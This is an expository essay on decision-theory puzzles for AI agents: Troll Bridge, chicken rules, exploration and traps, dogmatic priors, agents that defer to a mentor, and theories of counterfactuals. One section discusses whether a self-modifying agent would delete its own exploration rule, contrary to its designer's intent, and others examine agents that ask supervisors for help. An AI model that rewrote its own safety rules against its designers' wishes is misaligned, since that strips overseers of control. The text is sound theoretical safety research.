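A third commenter distinguished what an observer should believe from what the agent should consider when choosing, which seems to be where the disagreement lies. B is the right belief for an observer who knows the agent's program. This observer should expect an explosion if the agent starts to cross, because only an inconsistency would make it do so. The agent needs to work out what its choice would cause, so it should ignore what the choice would reveal about its logic. Demski agreed that this was the problem he had in mind. On this view, the proof contains no false step, and the agent's only mistake is using B to choose its action.

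This also explains why the defence works better for the proof-searching agent. That agent cannot express a moderate risk, and staying is the cautious choice when it cannot prove that crossing is safe. The probabilistic agent can express the risk but then discards its own estimate.

Demski does not claim that such cases are common. He suggests they might matter if a far more capable intelligence set out to manipulate an artificial agent, but he does not rank this high among his worries. He uses outlandish examples because they are simple enough to show exactly what a decision theory recommends, which is hard to work out for realistic situations.

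### Could the agent simply stop thinking?

Another suggestion was that the agent should cross before it thinks of the proof. The commenter described a traveller who reasons, "The troll punishes only bad reasons, and I am generally reasonable, so I should be fine", and then deliberately stops thinking about it. A program could have an action for abandoning a line of thought and regularly consider whether to use it.

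Demski replied that the agent needs a reason to stop. If its reason is that it has found the proof, it has stopped too late. An agent that computes conditional expectations must also finish the computation before it can act, so the proposal requires an agent that has usable beliefs at every stage of its thinking. A logical inductor has such beliefs, but its early ones are poor. Since the proof is short, the agent would have to stop very early, when its beliefs about everything else are least reliable. It would also never discover its mistake if it wrongly decided that a useful line of thought was harmful.

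The commenter then proposed that an agent that finds the proof could erase it, return to its earlier beliefs and mark that line of thought as forbidden. Demski pointed out that if the agent restored its earlier state exactly, it would find the same proof again. The agent therefore has to keep some trace of what happened, which might let it work out what it erased.

Forgetting can also leave an agent worse off. Demski imagines a powerful being that rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent ever realises the scheme exists. An agent that realises this and then forgets it is still subject to the scheme, but no longer knows which action earns the reward.

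The commenter's further argument seems stronger. The proof assumes that an agent with a proof of B crosses only because of its chicken rule. If the agent tends to avoid such proofs, it might cross because it refused to follow that line of thought, which need not count as a dumb reason. The step from crossing to an explosion then fails. The commenter did not know whether a more complicated proof would catch this agent too. Demski replied that such an agent no longer bases its expectations on everything it can prove, and that any agent that gets across must give this up in some way.

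### What the chicken rule prevents and what it permits

All versions of the proof depend on a chicken rule or something that serves the same purpose. Removing the rule would leave the agent open to the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem, which the rule is meant to block and which can arise even without a troll.

An agent that has no chicken rule and stays whenever it has a proof of B can fall for the 5-and-10 argument at the same bridge. A proof of B makes it stay, and B is then true simply because it does not cross. The argument does not involve the troll, so the agent could refuse to cross an ordinary bridge.

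With a chicken rule, the agent cannot rule out that it will cross, and staying is no longer enough to make B true. If the rule made the agent cross an ordinary bridge, the bridge would hold and B would be false, so the spurious proof fails. But if the rule made it cross the troll's bridge, the bridge would explode. This makes B true again, and the proof succeeds.

| | Ordinary bridge | Troll's bridge |
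|---|---|---|
| Agent without a chicken rule | May refuse because of a spurious proof | May refuse because of a spurious proof |
| Agent with a chicken rule | Crosses | Refuses because of the Troll Bridge proof |

Demski calls this a catch-22. He thinks it would be too drastic to drop the chicken rule, even if Troll Bridge can be taken as proof that the rule does not do its job, because spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. A comment on *Musings on Exploration* suggests that an agent might rely on the rule in general but choose not to use it at the troll's bridge. This choice is delicate because the rule affects the agent even when it is never triggered. What the agent would do if it found a proof of its own next action determines what it can sensibly conclude about its options when it finds no such proof.

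Replacing the rule would require some other way to reject spurious proofs, perhaps a full theory of logical counterfactuals. Some of the candidates already fail on variants of Troll Bridge. Demski also leaves open the possibility that the problem is too hard to solve, in which case agents that reason about their own logic will remain vulnerable to it.

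## Exploring only when information is worth the risk, or asking a supervisor

Even without trolls, an agent forced to try everything will eventually do something it cannot undo, so some researchers would drop the separate exploration rule. *Musings on Exploration* lists three actions that no agent should explore: launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward close to the ground, and overwriting its own source code with random bits. Without the rule, an agent must judge for itself when a trial is worth making, or ask a supervisor to make the risky choices.

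### Actions that cannot be undone

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example of a trap. One action gives a reward of 1 every round, and the other moves the agent permanently to a state where the reward is always 0. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only find out by trying an action that might trap it, so no algorithm does well in both.

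Letting exploration fade does not remove the danger. If the agent takes the trap action with probability 1/n in each round n from the second onward, the chance that it has avoided the trap after N rounds is

½ · ⅔ · ¾ · … · (N − 1)/N = 1/N,

or one in a million after a million rounds.

Most theories of learning avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that something regularly returns the agent to its starting point. Others compare the agent only with what it could still achieve from its current position. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent that has fallen into a trap does perfectly by this standard, because nothing it does there makes any difference.

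### The cost of a guarantee in every environment

Even this forgiving standard is dangerous to meet. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents guaranteed to learn in any environment a computer could simulate. A policy's value is the weighted average of its expected future rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards weighted less. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1.

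The theorem assumes that no course of action in the agent's actual environment brings its value ever closer to 1, so the agent never finds a near-perfect reward to settle for. Under that assumption, every definable event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent has no recurring, recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than some fixed probability. The agent will therefore either be destroyed or lose every means of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it had no way to harm itself.

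The proof shows that such an agent must try everything. Imagine that it has jumped off a roof five times, with bad results, and never does so again. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen so far but gives maximal reward forever after the sixth jump. The agent must do well there too, and it cannot tell the two environments apart, so it has to jump again. The same argument then applies to the seventh jump. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about 0.004%. (The theorem sets no time limit, so destruction could come very late.)

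A slightly weaker version applies to agents that only need to be nearly optimal on average over time. Three known designs have one of these guarantees. The first uses Thompson sampling over whole environments, and the other two explore more when they expect to learn more. Cohen and colleagues note that the conclusion holds for all three even without the assumption about near-perfect rewards.

These agents explore in quite different ways, so replacing one exploration rule with another does not make an agent safe. The designer has to give up the guarantee that the agent will eventually do well in every computable environment. People give up this kind of guarantee all the time. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he accepted that he would never find out.

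### Exploring when the trial is worth its price

A Bayes-optimal agent gives up that guarantee. It assigns a probability to each environment it might be in and follows the plan with the highest expected total reward. Because the plan covers what the agent will do after each possible result, the agent values an action for the information it would provide as well as for its immediate reward. The ideal case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers every computable environment, and no real computer could run it.

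Cohen and colleagues work through a small example. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never pay. Each round counts for 90% as much as the one before. The agent initially gives a probability of 0.25 to the second action paying from the start. If it tries that action once and returns to the first if it gets nothing, its value is

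0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never trying. So it should explore. But if the agent tries the action in round 100 and still gets 0, the probability that it will ever pay falls to 1/103. Another trial is then worth at most 0.455, and the agent stops for good.

The same calculation separates safe trials from dangerous ones. Suppose an agent can get a sure 0.5 each round or pull an unknown lever that might give 1 every round forever. If a failure means getting 0 for only one round, the lever is worth pulling when the chance of success is above 9%. If a failure means getting 0 forever, the chance must be above 50%. Epsilon-exploration would pull both levers equally often.

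*Musings on Exploration* recommends exploring only when the information is worth the risk, and criticizes logical-inductor decision theory for scoring each round separately. An agent that considers one round at a time cannot represent an action that ruins all later rounds, or a trial whose later benefits outweigh its immediate loss. However, a troll can still exploit a Bayes-optimal agent by punishing it when it crosses the bridge only for information.

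### A prior that does the troll's work

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only as much as its initial beliefs recommend, and these can recommend nothing at all. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI can be made to follow almost any fixed policy. They pick a computable policy and construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows it, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. They then mix this environment with ordinary beliefs, written ξ:

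new prior = ½ · (punishing environment) + (ε/2) · ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. They call the result a dogmatic prior.

While the agent obeys, the punishing environment and the ordinary beliefs make the same predictions, so the agent's observations don't change their relative weights. The probability of the punishing environment stays at 1/(1 + ε), so the agent expects at most ε/(1 + ε) from deviating. It therefore obeys as long as it expects more than ε from obeying.

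Suppose the dogmatic prior is built for the policy "never cross the bridge" with ε = 0.01. The agent is then 99% sure that crossing would bring it 0 forever. It values crossing at less than 0.01 and staying at 0.5, so it never crosses, even if the bridge is sound. The prior keeps the agent off the bridge, as the troll does, but without any failed crossings. The agent never corrects the prior because it never tests it, as with the rich trader's errors in the 5-and-10 problem.

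Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing. But an agent that cares only about its next reward ignores the threat of later punishment and predicts well. Bayes-optimal agents also learn to act optimally in a class of environments without traps if they look further and further ahead over time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result on dogmatic priors to more classes of environments.

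*Musings on Exploration* concedes that an exploration rule would fix this agent's problem when the bridge is sound. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding Thompson sampling to AIXI to lessen the problem. But Cohen and colleagues show that agents using Thompson sampling over environments, among other designs, end up destroyed or incapacitated. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp, another of these designs, must sometimes take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent that explores enough to escape any bad prior will also enter real traps.

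### Whether other evidence can expose false traps

*Musings on Exploration* argues that false traps will probably cause little trouble in practice, because an agent can usually investigate a danger indirectly. Small nuclear tests in uninhabited areas show what a full arsenal would do. If a very powerful particle accelerator could destroy the universe, the physics responsible should leave traces at lower energies. A false trap can mislead the agent only if taking the action is the only way to expose it. A world with such a trap would need an extra law of nature that applies only to that action, and a prior that favours simple worlds penalises such a law. If the law takes 20 bits to describe, the world with the trap starts out about a millionth as likely as the world without it.

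This is a good reply for an agent with a reasonable prior, but it does not answer Leike and Hutter's objection. Their punishing environment meets the post's condition because it matches the ordinary one until the agent deviates. The penalty also depends on the choice of programming language. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic prior makes the punishing environment a hundred times as likely as the ordinary beliefs, yet ordinary programs are only about seven bits longer in the language behind that prior. Requiring the language to translate easily into a standard one would not solve this because, as Leike and Hutter observe, one would still have to choose the standard.

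A commenter on the post raised the further problem that an agent's prior may include simple hypotheses that predict well for a long time and then, at a critical decision, switch to predictions designed to manipulate the agent. The agent cannot detect such a hypothesis from earlier evidence, because the hypothesis predicts correctly until the switch.

The commenter also questioned whether one can define a trap without first choosing how to describe one's uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. If this is a single environment with random outcomes, A is the better choice, and an agent that takes A and ends up in hell has made no mistake. But one can also describe the situation as several deterministic environments. In some of them, A leads to hell and B to heaven, so A is a trap. The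 agent's overall probabilities and best choice are the same under both descriptions.

So nobody can promise an agent that avoids every trap, because a deeper theory might reveal traps in what now looks like chance. The commenter's realistic aim is an agent that acts optimally by its designers' beliefs. That seems right, but it limits what the reply about indirect evidence can achieve, because whether a trap is false and how much evidence is enough to dismiss it depend on a prior that someone has to choose. A dogmatic agent that refuses to cross is acting optimally by its own beliefs.

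### Would an agent remove its own exploration rule?

*Musings on Exploration* predicts that an agent able to rewrite its own program would delete its exploration rule as it matured. At any given time, AIXI expects more value from following its best plan than from adding forced exploration to it. In the example with the uncertain second action, an agent that has failed in round 100 expects another forced trial to lower its value from 0.5 to at most 0.455.

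Another commenter was not convinced, arguing that if exploration is useful and the agent can recognise this, it has a reason to keep the rule. The chicken rule is a clear case, because the agent could see that deleting it would destroy its ability to reason about actions it does not take. The commenter thought the same might apply to exploration, but warned that the two rules may be less alike than they appear.

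The two positions apply to different agents. The argument for deleting the rule works if the agent can already evaluate every plan, as AIXI can by definition. An agent that needs the rule to form sensible expectations cannot use those expectations to show that the rule is useless. Limited computation is another reason to keep the rule. The commenter who questioned the notion of a trap pointed out that for some problems a computer can run posterior sampling, a form of Thompson sampling, quickly, while the Bayes-optimal plan probably takes too much computation to find. An agent that cannot compute that plan does not know what to replace its rule with.

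Even where the argument for deletion works, it shows only that the agent would prefer to delete the exploration rule. The dogmatic agent expects an exploratory crossing to reduce its value from 0.5 to below 0.01, so it has a far stronger motive to delete the rule than the agent that failed in round 100. But if the bridge is sound, only the rule would correct the dogmatic agent's mistake. A designer who wants exploration to protect against a bad prior therefore cannot let the agent decide whether to keep the rule.

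### Asking a supervisor

An agent can also get information about dangerous actions from someone who already knows which ones to avoid. An early proposal, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lets the agent hand any choice to an advisor who knows both the environment and the goal, while the agent knows neither. In Kosoy's 2019 version, the agent observes its rewards and has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and how the advisor behaves. It proceeds as follows:

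1. At the start of each stretch of rounds, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and plans the best actions under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks the hypotheses it has not yet discarded. If the advisor might take that action under all of them, the agent takes it.
3. If the advisor would never take the action under at least one of them, the agent delegates. The advisor chooses, and the agent observes both the choice and the result.
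4. The agent updates its probabilities and discards any hypothesis that falls below a threshold.

The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and it must have at least a small probability of taking the best action. Under these conditions, an action is safe if the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis, unless the agent has wrongly discarded the true hypothesis. A suitable threshold makes that error unlikely.

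In Kosoy's example with the two swapped actions, each action is a trap under one of the two hypotheses, so the agent delegates the first round to the advisor, who takes the safe action. The advisor would never have taken that action under the other hypothesis, so the agent discards that hypothesis and needs no more help.

The advisor does not have to be good at the task. Where nothing is dangerous, even an advisor that acts at random meets both conditions, and the agent learns to outperform it. If the agent looks about a million rounds ahead, its total loss is on the order of 32,000 and it delegates about 32 times, before multiplying by factors that grow with the number of hypotheses. The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

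Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed an agent called Mentee for any computable environment. Mentee defers to a mentor at random, and is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor act. It starts with only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of deferring falls to zero. Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, if its planning horizon does not keep growing and its hypotheses include the mentor's true policy. Deferring also limits the harm from a dogmatic prior, because if the mentor crosses a sound bridge and nothing terrible happens, Mentee can rule out the punishing environment.

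Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a 20% chance of being a trap that took away 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than its mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. Mentee's exploration is safe, but when it isn't exploring, it may still generalise badly and walk into a trap.

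Cohen and Hutter (2020) address that weakness in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent considers its most probable hypotheses until their probabilities add up to, say, 95%, then plans for the worst case among them. If three hypotheses have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, it must consider all three, because the first two total only 90%. A 10% chance that a bridge is lethal is therefore enough to stop it from crossing. The agent tends to defer to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this worst case. It comes to match the mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often. If it is sufficiently pessimistic, it will also probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers could not have specified the event.

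Cohen and Hutter also warn against relying on a mentor who only watches and intervenes. People may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it would never occur to them, and may fail to recognise the danger when an agent begins it.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent that can ask a mentor for help must either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent can avoid both outcomes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, and if what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones.

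Plaut and colleagues' 2025 algorithm uses these assumptions to earn high rewards in an unlimited number of situations, some with irreversible consequences. It predicts what the mentor would do and checks whether the mentor has chosen that action in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks the mentor and follows the answer. To improve its predictions, it also asks at random times. Both the number of requests and the total shortfall from the mentor's performance grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

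That growth can still be fast. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about 32,000 requests in a million rounds if one number describes each situation, and about 530,000 if ten numbers do. The algorithm must also measure similarity between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### When the troll can see a request for help

All of these designs except the dogmatic one still have a trigger. Asking for help may be the easiest trigger to detect, because the agent has to send a message to someone else.

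| Design | What leads it to explore or ask | What a troll would have to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal agent | Information is worth more than it costs | The agent's beliefs and how far ahead it looks |
| The same with a dogmatic prior | Nothing, while obeying pays well enough | Nothing, since the agent already stays |
| Kosoy's agent | The advisor might never take the action; a random draw among hypotheses | The request, or the draw |
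| Mentee | A random draw, likelier when there is more to learn | The request |
| Cohen and Hutter's agent | The mentor seems likely to beat the worst case | The request |
| Plaut and colleagues' agent | An unfamiliar situation, or a random check | The request |

Whether asking a supervisor helps depends largely on whose reasons the troll judges. If the supervisor takes over at the bridge and crosses because crossing is the better action, that is a good reason. If the troll accepts it, the bridge holds, and an agent that had estimated crossing at 0.4 sees a payoff of 1 and can cross deliberately from then on. If the troll instead treats the agent's request for help as exploration, every supervised crossing fails. Kosoy's agent and both mentor agents learn from those payoffs, so they would conclude that crossing is worthless. The guarantees for these agents do not cover this case, because they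 assume that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it. Mentee's protection against dogmatic priors depends on the same assumption.

Plaut and colleagues' agent would behave differently, because it learns only from the mentor's choices, not from its own rewards. Suppose the mentor always advises crossing, and the troll destroys the bridge in every round in which the agent asks. If one number describes each situation, the agent asks in about 32,000 of a million rounds and earns 0 in those rounds. In the rest, it crosses because it predicts that the mentor would, and the bridge holds. It earns about 968,000 in total, compared with 500,000 for always staying.

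This works only while the mentor's advice stays the same, as the theory assumes. A human mentor who saw every supervised crossing end in an explosion would probably start telling the agent to stay.

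## Changing how an agent evaluates actions it does not take

The agent in the Troll Bridge proof stays because it values crossing by conditional expectation, which falls to −10 once the agent has proved that crossing yields −10. An agent with a separate counterfactual for each action could accept the same proof and still expect +10 from crossing. Eisenstat originally presented Troll Bridge as an argument for separate counterfactuals. Demski resisted it for a long time because nobody could say what the correct counterfactuals are, that is, what would happen if a fixed program gave a different output.

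In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski says that a comparison with probability theory changed his mind. Probability theory sets a few consistency rules, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, but it doesn't determine which beliefs are correct and leaves the rest to the individual. A theory of counterfactuals could do the same, and the problem would then be how strict to make its rules.

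### The permissive theory

Demski first describes a permissive theory whose one firm rule is that the counterfactual for the action the agent takes must match what happens. If the agent believes crossing would yield +10, but it crosses and gets −10, the belief was wrong. The agent may believe almost anything about actions it does not take. It always takes the action with the best counterfactual. It has no chicken rule or forced exploration, and tries an uncertain action only when the information seems worth it.

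This blocks the Troll Bridge proof at one step. Let B again be the statement "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10", and suppose that the agent's logic proves B and the agent crosses. In the original proof, crossing could not have looked better than staying, so the chicken rule must have triggered, and the troll blows up the bridge. But the permissive agent may have crossed because crossing looked better, since its counterfactual can stay at +10 despite the proof. It has no chicken rule for the troll to punish, and nothing indicates that its logic is inconsistent. The explosion therefore does not follow, and the proof cannot show that B is true if it is provable, which Löb's theorem requires.

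A commenter worried that someone could repeat the argument inside whatever system the agent uses to reason about counterfactuals. Demski replied that the permissive theory keeps this system too weak for the argument to work. He left open how many axioms one could add before it would work again.

### A bet against the permissive theory

Demski rejects the permissive theory because a bookmaker can take money from an agent whose counterfactuals differ from its conditional expectations. In one Newcomb problem, the small box holds $1, and the big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the big box. The agent thinks it has a 10% chance of taking only the big box, and its counterfactuals treat the boxes' contents as already settled. Its counterfactual expectation is therefore $1 (10% of $10) for taking only the big box and $2 for taking both. Its conditional expectation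 for taking only the big box is $10, because the predictor is always right.

1. Before the decision, the bookmaker offers a contract for 20 cents. If the agent takes one box, the contract pays its winnings minus $1. If it takes both, the contract pays nothing.
2. The agent values the contract using its ordinary probabilities, at 0.1 · (10 − 1) = $0.90, so it buys.
3. At the moment of decision, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for 10 cents. The agent now uses its counterfactuals. If it took both boxes, the contract would pay nothing. If it took one, it would expect to win $1, so the contract would again pay nothing. It sells.

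The agent has lost 10 cents whichever action it takes, and it learned nothing between the two trades that could justify changing its mind. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) makes a related argument against causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would cause. In the paper's first scenario, an agent that follows the theory loses money on average in a single choice. The paper then extends this scenario to a series of choices in which the loss is certain.

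Demski's bet works only if the agent thinks it might take the action. An agent that was certain it would take both boxes would consider the contract worthless and not buy it. If it gave one-boxing a probability of 0.1%, the contract would be worth about a cent. The permissive theory has no chicken rule to keep such probabilities above zero, so an agent that knows its own next action is safe from the bookmaker. Demski accepts this, but thinks realistic agents rarely know their next action.

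Another commenter pointed out that if the 10% comes entirely from forced random exploration, then whenever the contract pays, the agent does not choose whether to sell it. It might then keep the contract and collect $9, so the loss is no longer certain. Demski answered that the theory would still advise the agent to sell, which is bad advice. This is a weaker complaint because it concerns the theory's advice rather than the agent's losses.

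### A predictor that rewards exploration

Permissive agents may also fail to learn from experience. Suppose an agent faces the same Newcomb problem repeatedly and gets its counterfactuals from a market. Most of the money in the market backs the view that the boxes' contents are already fixed, but a rival trader believes that taking one box always earns $10 and taking both always earns $1. In a round where the agent is equally likely to take either action, the market prices the one-box counterfactual at $5 and the two-box counterfactual at $6, so the rival buys the first and sells the second.

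The agent takes one box and finds $10, so the rival gains $5 on the first bet. If the second bet were an ordinary conditional bet, it would now be void, the rival would grow richer and the market would learn. But under the permissive theory, the counterfactual about taking both boxes keeps its value. Since the big box was full, the market now values taking both at $11. The rival sold at $6, so it loses $5 and breaks even overall, and nothing will ever show that it was right. Demski suspects that no rival can profit here, but leaves the question open.

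Eisenstat once defended the agent's beliefs as reasonable because they would be correct about a different predictor. That other predictor fills the big box when the agent takes only that box as exploration, but leaves it empty when the agent does so because it rates that action best.

| | Ordinary predictor | Predictor that rewards exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes both boxes | $1 | $1 |
| Agent takes one box to explore | $10 | $10 |
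| Agent takes one box deliberately | $10 | $0 |

An agent that takes one box only when it explores never sees the last row, so it cannot tell the predictors apart. The predictor reverses the troll's trick by making a bad action look good when the agent explores.

Demski agrees that learning is impossible with such a predictor, but he does not think this excuses an agent that also fails with the ordinary one. He suspects a trade-off. A theory strict enough to let an agent learn from ordinary experiments may also keep it from taking seriously the idea that someone is tricking it on exploratory rounds. A permissive agent can believe this, and does well if it starts with the belief and the belief is true. At the troll's bridge, a pessimistic agent needs this kind of belief, namely that crossing fails only when it explores.

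### The restrictive theory

Demski's preferred theory adds rules that bring the counterfactuals closer to the conditional expectations as the agent gains experience, at least where it gets good feedback. The two may still differ inside a hypothetical argument.

He gives the example of an agent whose counterfactuals are +10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and whose conditional expectations are the same. Supposing that B has a proof lowers the conditional expectation of crossing to −10 but leaves the counterfactual at +10. Under that supposition, the agent still crosses and the bridge holds, so the argument for B fails. Without a proof of B, the conditional expectation can stay at +10. The two numbers would differ only in a situation that never arises, so a bookmaker could not exploit the difference.

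A troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations differ, and the proof would then work again. If B were provable and the agent crossed, its conditional expectation would be −10 and its counterfactual expectation would have to be higher, so the troll would blow up the bridge. Demski replies that this troll punishes every agent that does not decide by conditional expectations, while agents that do decide that way refuse to cross. No agent can get across, so staying is no longer a mistake. This reply defends the theory, but it is less reassuring to a designer who fears manipulation, because an environment that could compute both expectations could still keep the agent off the bridge.

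The two numbers in the illustration agree only because Demski chose them, and he has not found a rule that would make them agree. Such a rule has to let counterfactuals change with experience but not with every proof. If a counterfactual fell to −10 as soon as B had a proof, the original argument would still work. Demski also leaves open what a restrictive agent could learn, and whether it would keep its own decision rule if it could rewrite itself. His proposal would not cover problems that require an agent to ignore some of what it has observed.

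### Conditional bets that ignore proofs

A new kind of conditional bet could supply the missing rule. In a logical inductor, traders build conditional bets from ordinary shares, and a proof directly changes the value of those shares. If the agent's logic proves B, a share of "the agent crosses and gets +10" becomes worthless, and the conditional probability of +10 falls to zero even if the agent never crosses.

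Demski suggests trading the whole bet as a single contract. It pays $1 if the agent crosses and gets +10, pays nothing if the agent crosses and doesn't get +10, and returns the buyer's money if the agent stays. A trader who trusts a proof of B can sell this contract, but profits only if the agent crosses and the bridge explodes, and loses money if the agent crosses and the bridge holds. The price can therefore keep reflecting what happens at the bridge even when a proof implies a different outcome.

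This means abandoning the standard formula for conditional probability even where it is defined. Philosophers have objected to using the formula as a definition because it fails when the condition has probability zero, but Demski knows of none who reject it when the probability is above zero.

Refundable contracts probably also require bringing back the chicken rule, since a contract about crossing provides no information if the agent is certain to stay. Demski thinks the rule does no harm here. If the agent crosses despite a proof of B, either the chicken rule triggered or the contracts gave crossing a higher value than staying. A higher value is a good reason to cross, so the proof cannot establish that the troll strikes. He recalled that someone had worked out a similar contract for logical inductors, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat could not quickly reconstruct it.

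The contracts would not help a pessimistic agent whose exploration the troll punishes, because each explosion rewards the traders who bet against the bridge.

### Limiting how much traders can bet

*Passing Troll Bridge* develops a more detailed solution that keeps both exploration and ordinary conditional bets. It uses the same troll and payoffs as the simple learner's bridge, where staying yields 0.5.

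In a standard logical inductor, a trader that buys shares of a proved statement cannot lose, so its budget doesn't limit how many it buys. It can buy enough to overwhelm everyone who bets the other way. A proof that crossing fails therefore makes the market assign a high probability to that failure, which is the step needed to apply Löb's theorem. The post changes the budget rule so that the number of shares a trader can buy or sell in one round depends on its guaranteed wealth. A trader with a proof but little wealth can then no longer overwhelm a rich one.

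The designer also gives the market a rich trader called the enforcer. It starts buying shares in a successful crossing when their price falls below 51 cents, and would spend all its money if the price fell to 50.5 cents. While its money lasts, the market's estimate for crossing stays above 0.505. Once the market's estimate for staying is reliably within 0.005 of the true 0.5, the agent crosses. The enforcer pays at most 51 cents for a share that is worth $1 unless the crossing was exploratory. If 1% of crossings are exploratory, it gains at least 48 cents a share on average.

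The proof relies on the unproven claim that a rich player with favourable odds has a high probability of never falling level with a poorer opponent, whatever the opponent's strategy. The post's author is extremely confident that this claim is true. The proof also assumes that news of explosions does not reach the market sooner than news of safe crossings. Strictly speaking, the modified market is not a logical inductor, because some traders can exploit it, but the author found ways to recover all the original paper's theorems.

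The enforcer protects the agent as a firmly held high estimate protects a simple learner, and the risk of ruin takes the same form. It also has the same weakness, because the designer must decide in advance to favour crossing. This bias need not be permanent, since if the bridge were really broken, the enforcer's shares would be worthless and it would eventually run out of money. Even with the enforcer, the agent loses every exploratory crossing.

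Demski finds the approach interesting but unprincipled. If a market's prices do not fully reflect what it can prove, traders can profit, so by the usual standards the prices should be corrected. But correcting them would stop the agent from crossing, and no general principle explains why this case should be an exception. The post's author also calls the method hacky and expects the true solution to drop exploration entirely.

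The post also casts doubt on an older result, Garrabrant's version of the 5-and-10 problem, in which a rich trader keeps the agent taking 5 by betting wrongly about 10. If a proof appears that taking 10 pays 10, other traders can buy that statement without limit and overwhelm the rich trader. The post concludes that Garrabrant's kind of argument is therefore invalid for standard logical inductors. It suggests that the order in which proofs arrive may instead determine which bill the agent settles on.

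### Exploring where others can see it

*Predictable Exploration* addresses counterfactuals by letting others foresee the agent's exploration. An agent that predictably takes one box in Newcomb's problem finds the big box full and learns what regular one-boxing is worth. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, an agent that predictably cooperates encourages its opponent to defect.

Demski therefore suggests exploring policies that respond to the opponent. One of these, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the probability it gives to the opponent's cooperation. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the opponent cooperates with probability q and NicerBot with probability q + ε, the opponent earns

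1 + 2(q + ε) − q = 1 + q + 2ε.

The opponent earns more by cooperating more, until NicerBot is cooperating all the time. If an agent occasionally adopted NicerBot's policy and its opponents could see this, it would learn that the policy benefits it. But Demski notes that some simple logical-inductor agents would defect anyway, and that a shrewd opponent might defect to teach the agent to offer even more.

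The agent must still be unable to predict its own exploration, so Demski has it choose the policy using an early stage of its market. Only those who compute for longer can predict that stage's exploration. It is unclear how early the stage should be, since a very early market leads to foolish choices. One commenter proposed applying the chicken rule again at this higher level of reasoning, and repeating this as many times as the agent can, but expected the same problems to return at each level.

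*An environment for studying counterfactuals* proposes a test for this difficulty. The agent receives an observation that may reveal whether exploration is about to happen, then states what it expects from each action. The environment usually carries out the action with the highest expected utility, but occasionally an exploratory one. The agent does well if it earns high utility and its forecast for the action taken is accurate. An agent that ignores the observation can rely on its exploratory record and do fairly well, but it loses any other information the observation contains. An agent that uses the observation may learn that it is not exploring, and then some actions have probability zero and it has no clear way to evaluate them.

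A commenter there called exploration a hack and argued that unfinished reasoning should supply enough uncertainty without it. Another asked why bandit algorithms then depend on exploration. The first replied that those algorithms explore to collect information for later rounds, but that exploration is a hack when its only purpose is to make the counterfactuals of a single decision well defined.

Predictable exploration does not protect an agent from the troll, because the troll benefits from foreseeing it. If Demski's unchecked proof is correct, a logical inductor that chooses policies would eventually refuse to cross anyway.

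### Supposing a different program

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor describes an approach she calls policy-dependent source code, in which an agent evaluates an action it does not take by imagining a consistent world where it runs a different program. If a robot reads its own code and then goes left, it evaluates going right by supposing that it had different code and read that code instead. Taylor argues that the agent should not ask what would happen if its actual program gave a different output, because a program's output is a mathematical fact and the question describes a contradictory world.

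Taylor argues that this makes the chicken rule unnecessary. A proof that the agent will take the $5 is about its actual program. When the agent considers taking the $10, it supposes that it runs a different program, so the proof does not affect the result. Exploration then matters only for building a good model of the world, which any design has to do.

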